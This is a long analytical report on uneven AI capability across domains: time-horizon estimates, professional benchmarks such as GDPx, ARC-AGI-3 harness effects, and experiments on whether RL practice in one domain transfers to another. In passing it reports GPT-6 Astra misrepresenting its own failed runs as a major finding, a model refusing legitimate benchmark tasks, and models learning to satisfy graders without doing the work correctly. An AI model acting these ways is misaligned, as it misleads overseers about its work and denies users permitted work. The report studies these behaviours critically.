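| Kind of work (data to mid-2025) | Time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a separate method | Doubling about every 20 months |
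| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

Science questions and software tasks have little subject matter in common, so their similar horizons are some evidence of broad ability. But all the benchmarks in the top row consist of text with answers a machine can score. Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI progress has sped up has the same restriction. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

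Models scored much lower on computer use than on other kinds of work. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, traced 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model can know which menu to open and still fail the task because it misses the menu. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also did poorly on a web benchmark that gave them the underlying structure of each page instead of a picture.

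The video benchmarks showed a limit of the method. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. METR extrapolated from those scores that success would drop below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long film may need only two or three moments from it, so a longer film doesn't add many steps, and the result doesn't mean that the model could do 16 hours of skilled work. Similarly, on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

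In 2026 METR put more weight on the differences between domains. In January, one of the researchers behind the measure wrote for METR that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on software was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A new comparison across domains would therefore lack a firm figure for software, which used to be the reference point.

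### How long a hundredfold gap lasts

If horizons grow exponentially, the ratio between two domains' horizons can be converted into a delay. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). At one doubling every four to seven months, computer use would need 27 to 46 months to reach the level that software had already reached. Counting from March 2025, it would get there between June 2027 and January 2029. A fortyfold gap is 5.3 doublings, or 21 to 37 months at the same pace. At self-driving's pace of 20 months per doubling, a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of 11 years.

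By the time computer use reached software's old level, software would have improved further. If both domains double at the same rate, the hundredfold ratio between them never shrinks. For a field that needs a particular skill, the delay usually matters more than the ratio, because the skill becomes useful once it is good enough for the job, however far ahead software may be.

The calculation also assumes steady growth, but the horizon could jump if a single obstacle, such as poor clicking, disappeared within one or two model releases. This seems to have partly happened. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

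Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, and its predecessor took 75. These figures measure the models' working time, so they aren't horizons, which depend on how long people take. The forecast starts from a horizon of one minute in March 2025, which 18 months of growth at METR's rates would raise to between 6 and 23 minutes.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a rough test of computer use in which models play the card strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. A run takes a person much longer than a minute or two and can't be split into independent pieces. Computer use has clearly improved and may well be ahead of the schedule, although a popular game covered in the models' training data is easier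 than unfamiliar office software.

### Professional tasks chosen for their difficulty

School-style questions and timed software tasks cover little of what professionals do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, built a benchmark called GDPx for domains where it expects advanced AI to earn the most money. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported at the benchmark's launch in early November that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent overall, and that different models led in different domains.

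| Domain | Leading model at launch |
|---|---|
| Chip design, hardware design, quantitative trading | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Biology, software engineering | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| AI research ("recursive self-improvement"), materials science | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full |
| Finance, law | None; almost every model scored 0 |

The eleventh domain is alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended.

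By the end of the month, new releases had raised the top score by more than half. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 percent. Astra led overall despite being weak at software engineering, a pattern Epoch AI had already found in the previous version using its domain indices.

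The ranking of models within a domain is uncertain. GDPx has 206 tasks, fewer than 19 per domain on average, so one task can be worth about five percentage points. One or two tasks could easily change which model leads where scores are this low.

The zeros in finance and law are weaker evidence of narrow ability than they seem, because GDPx by default gives no partial credit in these two domains. A legal memo that meets eighteen of twenty requirements scores zero. This rule makes sense for a client who can't use a contract with two serious errors, but it is a bad measure of how much a model knows about law, and a lawyer might fix those two errors in an hour. Kan and colleagues switched to partial grading when they wanted more information about how models compared on these tasks.

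The tasks come from 14 specialised data companies. Such companies sell developers exercises and practice environments for training models. Low scores in law can increase demand for legal training material, so a supplier has a reason to prefer difficult tasks. These companies also have the expertise to write realistic tasks, and SemiAnalysis argues that tasks written without that expertise may be hard for the wrong reasons. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to want experienced lawyers' results on the same tasks, but not a reason to dismiss the scores.

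### Ordinary work at a research organisation

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. It received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would.

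Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of these requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. At 65 percent, someone still has to find and fix every fault, and the unmet requirements may be the hardest ones.

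In November, Hong reported that among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general capabilities index. GDPx ranks GPT-6.2 Astra higher. Part of the difference may be chance, since Epoch's test is small, but it also fits the "Claudiness" that Burnham found, which favours Claude models on office tasks.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. No model reached the level of an employee on any task, partly because of how Epoch maintains the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always make models look unready.

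The models' mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In the later round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

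These faults have little to do with AI research or chart design specifically. A biologist also has to notice when a surprising result comes from a badly prepared sample, and a historian has to decide which of forty documents matter. Models' weak judgement about their own work could therefore slow the use of AI in many fields at once, and improving it could help those fields without separate training for each. Epoch's tasks are too few to establish how far the weakness extends, but they show that a limitation shared across fields need not come from missing knowledge of a field.

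### Learning games that nobody explained

A model might do well at professional tasks because its developers trained it on similar ones. Chollet's stricter standard of generality is the ability to handle tasks unlike any that came before, which requires a different kind of test. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the third generation of Chollet's puzzles and the first in which the model has to act. It consists of turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal, so a player has to experiment to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

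The score compares the number of actions a model uses on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A score of 100 percent means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. This standard is demanding because many testers did not finish every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent.

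Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July. In the autumn, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter".

The harness, the software around the model, determines how much of its earlier work the model can use. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its recent moves and the short notes it had written, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The provider adapter keeps the reasoning and replaces the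 record with a summary when it gets too long.

Memory mattered more to Astra than the amount of reasoning it did.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, even the lowest setting beat the standard harness's best result by 34 points. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

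Astra's higher score, achieved with the adapter that keeps a record of its earlier reasoning, is still evidence of a broad ability to learn, because the adapter gives it no information about these particular games. Keeping such a record is useful in law and chemistry too, and OpenAI's products already do it. A person who forgot each plan after every move would also be slow to learn a game, but that wouldn't show that the person couldn't learn games. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as an equal test for every provider, and expects a future general system to manage with visible notes alone. That requirement is fair for testing whether the model can decide for itself what is worth writing down.

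A harness can provide more than memory. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). They did not change the models themselves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent with the standard harness, 38.3 percent with OpenAI's memory settings and 95.4 percent with this harness. The last score had two advantages over the others, because Zeng and colleagues reran weak games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, and because anyone can study the public games while designing a harness.

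Even so, the jump from 38 to 95 percent also shows a limitation. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently infer rules and plan, but it did not reliably organise those abilities into a method, so people had to supply one. If every research field needs engineers to design such a method, AI will spread more slowly than model scores suggest. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56 percent on a competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model that kept confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together rather than to any single component, which suggests that a good harness takes real work to build.

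Models may increasingly do that work themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In one maze, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and predicting where patrols would move. A laboratory would gain a lot from a model that could do the same for its instruments and data. That may be harder, though, because a maze follows fixed rules and responds immediately to every move.

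ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed-ended and far simpler than the real world, and it doesn't regard Astra as artificial general intelligence. The gap between models and people is wider in harder games. At the highest difficulty of Slay the Spire, Astra won 17 percent of runs, while top players win an estimated 85 percent. Models had less information about the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of runs at its hardest setting, compared with about 95 percent for top players.

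Learning within one game also differs from improving over many games. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models that repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, showed little evidence of learning from experience. Those models predate Astra, so the result may no longer hold. Research depends on learning from repeated experience, because scientists get better at a kind of experiment by doing it many times.

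### What can distort a comparison between domains

Testers often choose tasks that current models fail, to leave room for future models to improve. If they do this more strictly in one domain than in another, they can make a model's abilities look jagged when they are not. Suppose chemists and lawyers each write 100 ordinary tasks, and a model solves 70 in each set. The chemists publish all 100, but the lawyers publish only the 30 that the model failed. The model will score 70 percent in chemistry and close to zero in law, although it is equally good at both.

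The choice of benchmark tasks can also make models look more capable than they are. METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for domains that are about to see progress, which would make progress look faster than it is across all work. Benchmarks also rely heavily on tasks that a machine can grade. Developers can train models on any such task, so benchmarks favour the skills that are easiest to train. A program may pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised to maintain, and METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on such tests.

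Safety filters also distort comparisons. Developers add classifiers to block answers that might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and these sometimes block legitimate tasks too. Kan and colleagues found such effects in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They attribute Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology at launch to its weaker filters, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra itself refused tasks that its predecessor's filters had blocked. If a model could solve 30 percent of a set of biology tasks but a filter blocks half of its correct answers, it will score 15 percent. The lower figure is correct for a laboratory that can't get the filter lifted, but 30 percent is the right figure for judging whether the model's abilities extend to biology.

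Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness differs. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. The same problem affects comparisons of the latest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists 97.5 percent for Gemini 4 Argon with an adapter and 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 without one. With the standard harness, Gemini scores 49.8 percent, 31 points behind Claude.

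A single number for unevenness would hide most of these problems. A model that is one standard deviation above the human average in chemistry and one below it in law has a jaggedness index of 1, and so does a model with the opposite scores. A *jaggedness profile* lists the results by domain, so chemists and lawyers can each see the result for their own field. It is most useful if it also records the harness and how many answers the filters blocked. Astra would need two entries for ARC-AGI-3.

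Most of such a profile would currently be blank. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks of 923 American occupations and found at least minimal coverage of 208. Mercor sells training data and so gains from pointing out gaps, but coverage differs greatly between fields. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, 15 of 60 in science, and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

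## Training experiments: does practice in one field improve performance in another?

Gaps in benchmark coverage matter little if practice on tasks that a machine can score also makes a model better at nursing or geology. Otherwise, someone has to fill each gap separately.

Researchers can't answer this question from commercial models' scores, so they take one openly available model, train copies of it on different domains, and test every copy on all the domains. Most use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier judges the model's attempts.

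### One problem, eight attempts

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training works on a problem such as counting the positive divisors of 360. The prime factorisation of 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5, and adding one to each exponent and multiplying the results gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors.

The model attempts the problem several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Say that three of eight reach 24, while the other five forget to add one to the exponents and reach 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The verifier, here a short program, compares each final answer with 24 and gives a reward *R* of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own:

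A = R − (average R of the group)

The average is 3/8, or 0.375, so each correct attempt gets an advantage *A* of 0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to *A*. A cap on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too much at once. The program then moves on to the next problem.

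Training strengthens whatever the model's successful attempts contained, without showing it a worked solution. Some of that, such as the rule about exponents, helps only with problems about divisors. Other parts, such as a habit of testing a method on a smaller number first, could also help in chemistry or accounting.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 57 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a success rate of 1 percent the chance falls to 8 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is below 1 percent. Lin and colleagues get some training signal from problems where every attempt fails by giving longer failed attempts a small reward, to encourage exploration. But ordinary RLVR mostly improves abilities that a model already has to some degree.

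### Why mathematics and code came first

Training of this kind requires grading a very large number of answers. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used 512 problems and 16 attempts at each for every training step, which makes 8,192 answers to check. At five minutes per answer, a person would need about 683 hours, or four months of full-time work, to grade one step.

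Cheng and colleagues collected problems from six domains. In mathematics, logic, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will output) and questions about tables, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. In code, the model received a reward only if its program passed every test. Science answers were often free text, so a small language model judged whether they meant the same as the reference, and it sometimes made mistakes.

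Mathematics also had more usable problems. About a third of the 162,000 mathematics problems remained after the removal of duplicates, faulty problems and those of unsuitable difficulty. Only 1.6 percent of the 232,000 science problems remained, partly because Cheng and colleagues filtered them more strictly to compensate for noisier data and a less reliable judge. Much professional work doesn't even have a reference answer. Two good lawyers may draft the same clause differently, and there is no single correct draft for a program to compare theirs with.

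### Six domains, one model

Cheng and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain. The copies got better at mathematics, code and science whichever domain they were trained on. They improved at logic, simulation or tables mainly when trained on that same domain. The pattern was similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

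The difference can be large on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Cheng and colleagues' version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, scored 39 out of 100. Versions that three other groups had trained on mathematics, or on questions mostly from science and engineering, scored 1 or less.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the explanation is the text the model was trained on before any reinforcement learning. That text included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice could bring out the model's abilities in those fields. They also cite experiments in which even random rewards improved a model's mathematics, which would be very strange if the model had to learn something new from the reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, also attributes the effect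 to the earlier training text.

Those experiments worked well on Qwen models and much less well on other model families. Most studies of transfer use Qwen models, so they may overstate how readily practice in another field improves a model's performance in mathematics.

Practice in other domains also helped more on basic mathematics and programming tests than on hard contest problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained a copy mostly on harder mathematics, it scored 21.7 percent on a difficult competition, compared with 15.8 percent after training on the full range of problems. But its score on a basic programming test was 73.1 percent instead of 82.3 percent. Training a model to be as good as possible at mathematics may therefore make it worse at programming.

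### Real transfer or better formatting?

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems each. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
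| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The starting scores cast doubt on the apparent finding that logic practice helped mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. The model began at roughly 40 percent on the mathematics test, and the copy that practised logic ended at 60.6 percent. But *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 71.6 percent on the same test before any training.

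Each question on the science test has four options, so guessing should score 25 percent. The model started at about 10 percent, and mathematics practice raised its score to 19.6 percent, still worse than guessing. A score below chance usually means that a model isn't giving its answers in a form the grader can read. Practice in any field can teach a model to do that, and the resulting rise in its test score looks the same as transfer between fields.

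In Yin and colleagues' evaluation, the untrained model scored 43.4 percent on a version of the same science questions, and mathematics practice did not change that score. The practice did raise a basic programming score from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, even though the mathematics problems contained almost no programming. On the mathematics test, badly formatted answers made up only 1.8 percent of the untrained model's results, so most of the improvement there came from better reasoning.

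*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) suggests how much formatting can matter. After a model practised finding counterexamples to false theorems, its score on one general mathematics test rose from 13 to 65 percent. On a second test, where the model had already formatted its answers properly before this training, its score rose from 83 to 88 percent, a real gain but only a tenth as large. Training the model to copy worked solutions produced no gain on the second test, so the transfer came from reinforcement.

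The order of training also affects the results. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a copy of the model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83 percent on mathematics and 41 percent on science. A copy trained in the reverse order scored 78 percent on mathematics and 25 percent on science. Training on mathematics last evidently undid much of what the copy had learned about science.

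### Law, finance and medicine

Medicine, law and finance depend more on knowledge and interpretation than puzzles and equations do, which have exact answers. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks, including some from these fields, to compare 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-heavy benchmarks.

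Because the 18 models came from different developers who had used different methods, Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, the first on mathematics, the second on code and the third on knowledge-heavy questions. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with knowledge-heavy work. The third copy got better at mathematics but worse on the knowledge-heavy benchmarks.

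Hu and colleagues attribute this odd result to the variety of the material. Proofs and programs both proceed by fixed logical steps, but legal and medical questions may have little in common except that both are called "knowledge-heavy". On this view, a developer could not cover all the professions by training on a few of them.

The average for the 18 models is weaker evidence than it seems. Eight of them scored lower even in the domain their developers had trained them on, so their failure to improve elsewhere is little evidence about transfer. Formatting may have interfered here too. Hu and colleagues report that a model trained on finance fell from 3.26 to 1.28 percent on a medical benchmark, where guessing yes, no or maybe would score about a third. Their own experiment is better evidence, but it used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

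Transfer can also be large between fields that seem unrelated. For *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built programs that generate more than a hundred kinds of puzzle with answers. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and searching, and its score in algebra, where following an exact procedure helps, rose from 24 to 53 percent. Training on games raised the algebra score to 46 percent. Yet training on algebra and training on games each lowered the score by about two points on Chollet's abstract puzzles, which require the solver to discover the rule.

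### A rough transfer ratio

A simple ratio makes these results easier to compare:

transfer ratio = gain in the untrained domain / gain in the trained domain

A ratio of 1 means practice helped the untrained domain as much as the trained one, and 0 means it didn't help the untrained domain at all. Hu and colleagues' figures give the ratios below.

| Models | Gain where trained | Gain elsewhere | Ratio |
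|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics, tested on code | 2.18 | 4.77 | 2.2 |
| Trained on code, tested on mathematics | 9.49 | 15.44 | 1.6 |
| Trained on mathematics, code or both, tested on knowledge-heavy work | 5.82 (code) to 11.08 (mathematics) | −0.27 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| Own experiment: mathematics, tested on everything else | 3.13 | −1.81 | −0.6 |
| The same with a Llama model from Meta | 6.47 | 1.41 | 0.2 |

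Transfer from mathematics and code to knowledge-heavy work was close to zero. Transfer between mathematics and code was above 1, but this doesn't mean that code is the best way to teach mathematics, because a model that starts at 95 percent in one domain and 40 percent in the other has far more room to improve in the second.

The ratio is also unstable when the gain in the trained domain is small. If the fourth-row model's true gain were 1.5 points instead of 3.13, its ratio would roughly double. The ratio can even be positive when scores fall both in the trained domain and elsewhere. One of the 18 models lost 0.59 points in its trained domain and 0.34 elsewhere, which gives a ratio of 0.6.

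Dividing a domain's gain from practice in another domain by its gain from its own practice partly corrects for differences in room to improve. In Yang and colleagues' data, logic practice gives mathematics 94 percent of the benefit of mathematics practice, but mathematics practice gives logic only 12 percent of the benefit of logic practice. However, the effects of formatting remain whichever denominator is used.

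### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

Unlike a model that answers a question in one step, an agent acts repeatedly, sees the results, and has to learn how its surroundings respond. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained each agent in one of five simulated environments: a web shop, a search engine, a household, a grid world and a crafting game. Agents with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 41 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of 0.08. The ratio for agents with 3 billion parameters was 0.07.

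Practice in one field sometimes lowered performance in another. After the larger agent trained in the grid world, its score in the shop fell from 29 to 10 percent. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so the agent may have come to depend on the list. *Gym-V* (2026), which trained models on visual tasks, traces its worst cases of negative transfer to habits like this, which work in one domain but are wrong in another.

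Agents did much better on harder versions of the work they had practiced. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised the larger agent's score on hard ones by 60 points. *SEAL* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores in unfamiliar tool domains by only about one point. Changing the practice environments as the agent improved produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large, but each condition was trained only once.

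*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found far more transfer. Its 35-billion-parameter model learned to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands. The model's score rose by 14.2 points in that field, 11.5 in software repair, 11.8 in web search and 5.0 in using a standard set of connections to other programs, for an average transfer ratio of 0.66.

The model was larger than those of Xi and colleagues, and its task was to predict how an environment would respond, not to choose actions. All four domains are also software that responds to commands, so they have more in common than a shop and a kitchen do. Any of these differences could explain the result.

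### From small open models to the leading ones

The largest model in these experiments has 35 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers keep the training secret, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on them.

Model size alone did not increase transfer in the studies that checked. Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the trained domain without a matching gain elsewhere. There is still reason to expect more from a stronger model, because it succeeds at least occasionally in more domains, and reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to get started.

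Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of this using problems from a mathematics competition. They gave trained and untrained models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With 64 attempts, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one, which suggests that training had mostly made it more reliable at what it could already do. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model never caught up, so training may have taught the larger model something new.

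Commercial models provide indirect evidence. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to progress since 2023 on four measures. On three of them (the general capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), the best fit was separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Developers trained reasoning models heavily with reinforcement learning, and these three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where verifiers are plentiful.

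The fourth measure, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. These tasks also require programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from training on code didn't fully carry over even to a different way of programming. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short to rule out a change in pace.

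Acceleration in mathematics and programming also doesn't prove that transfer is low. Developers chose to train on those subjects, and the benchmarks measure them best. An equal improvement in geology could have gone unnoticed because nobody had a good test for it.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

In autumn 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Mitchell quotes the remark in The Yale Review and agrees that skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in models. In one of Mitchell's examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. A child who can solve the original problem seldom makes the mistake of subtracting the smaller kiwis, but the models tested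 did substantially worse when such details were added.

Mitchell attributes the difference to how people learn. Children are curious and experiment to find out how the world works, while a language model begins by passively predicting text. Reinforcement learning reduces this contrast somewhat, since the model tries things and learns from the results, but developers still choose the problems it practises on.

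The opposing view is that general skill emerges once training is broad enough. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) found that with more data and larger models, neural networks learn to solve new problems by combining familiar parts (*compositional generalisation*), provided the training examples cover enough of the possible tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because it recombines small skills learned earlier.

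Other experiments show the limits of simply adding more training examples. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer without intermediate steps. The models became almost perfect on familiar kinds of problem but failed badly on new combinations, even after more than 10 million examples. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that a model relying on pattern matching can swap one familiar fragment for an equivalent one, but can't reliably generalize beyond such swaps.

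The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests, because both hold that a model's success depends on what its training covered. A model that has practised reading tables, comparing dates and quoting from documents could review a lease for the first time if the review required only those skills. It would probably fail if the review also required judging which clause a court would refuse to enforce, and nothing in its training resembled that judgement. The two sides still disagree about how much of a profession consists of parts that a model has already practised.

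A system can also generalise worse than people from each example and still have broader skills, because it can practise far more. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on games that nobody had explained to it is strong evidence of broad skill. It doesn't refute Sutskever, because outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra had practised. A skill that a model learned inefficiently is still useful, but inefficient learning makes skills harder to acquire in fields where practice material is scarce.

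### Ways to widen coverage

Where no program can check an answer, developers can write down what a good one should contain. A lawyer might list twenty requirements for a memo, such as citing the governing statute or pointing out that a deadline has passed. A second language model then marks which requirements each draft meets, and the share met becomes the reward. If eight drafts meet between nine and fourteen requirements, the better drafts get positive advantages. A verifier that required all twenty would give every draft zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

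The weakness of this method is the grader. A model in training can learn to mention the statute confidently without applying it correctly, and a grader that misses the error will reinforce this behavior. Experts in the field also have to spend time writing the criteria for each kind of task.

A learned reward model is trained on people's choices between answers. It scores a whole response without a reference answer, so no one has to write one. Yin and colleagues had one copy of a model practice on everyday requests, scored by a reward model, and another copy practice on mathematics, checked by a verifier.

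| Copy | Mathematics test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Everyday requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The copy that practised everyday requests did almost as well at mathematics as the copy that practised mathematics, and twice as well in conversation. Broad practice may therefore prepare a model better for varied work than narrow practice with perfect grading, even if the broad practice is graded imperfectly. However, another language model judged the conversations, and an answer that people like isn't always sound medical or legal advice. Combining a verifier with a preference-based reward may work better still. In mathematics, *G3PO* (2026) found no consistent advantage for either one alone, and a mixture did better than both.

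Agents practise in training environments, which developers buy from specialised companies. An environment for accounting might contain a fictional company's ledger and email, copies of its software, several hundred tasks and a way to grade the results. The results of Xi and colleagues suggest that practice in an environment for online shops would do little to improve an agent's performance in hospital administration, although agents that practised in several environments did well in all of them. Programs such as those of Stojanovski and colleagues can cheaply produce unlimited practice, but only for tasks whose answers a program can work out.

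Developers can also change the harness so that an unfamiliar task reaches the model as a series of familiar ones. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tests a harness that keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes a short program that splits the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model with a simple question, and combines the answers. For example, to count the spam in thousands of messages, the program sends each copy a few messages, asks which are spam, and adds up the results.

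Zhang and colleagues trained a model in this harness to sort questions by type, then tested it on a spam task with a file about four times as long. The new task needed the same program with a different question in the middle, and the model got better at it as training went on. A copy that had to read the whole file itself improved on the training task but transferred poorly to the new one. On other tasks, the harness handled inputs up to 64 times as long as those in training.

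The improvement depended on the new tasks sharing a structure with the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried eight harder benchmarks that had to be split up in other ways, the same training raised a strong model's average only from 46.1 to 48.5 percent. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 study examples from each benchmark and invent artificial tasks that needed the same kind of program. Practice on about 9,500 solutions from those tasks raised the average to 58.5 percent. A person or model still has to know what work in the new domain looks like, but artificial exercises can replace much of the expensive practice material.

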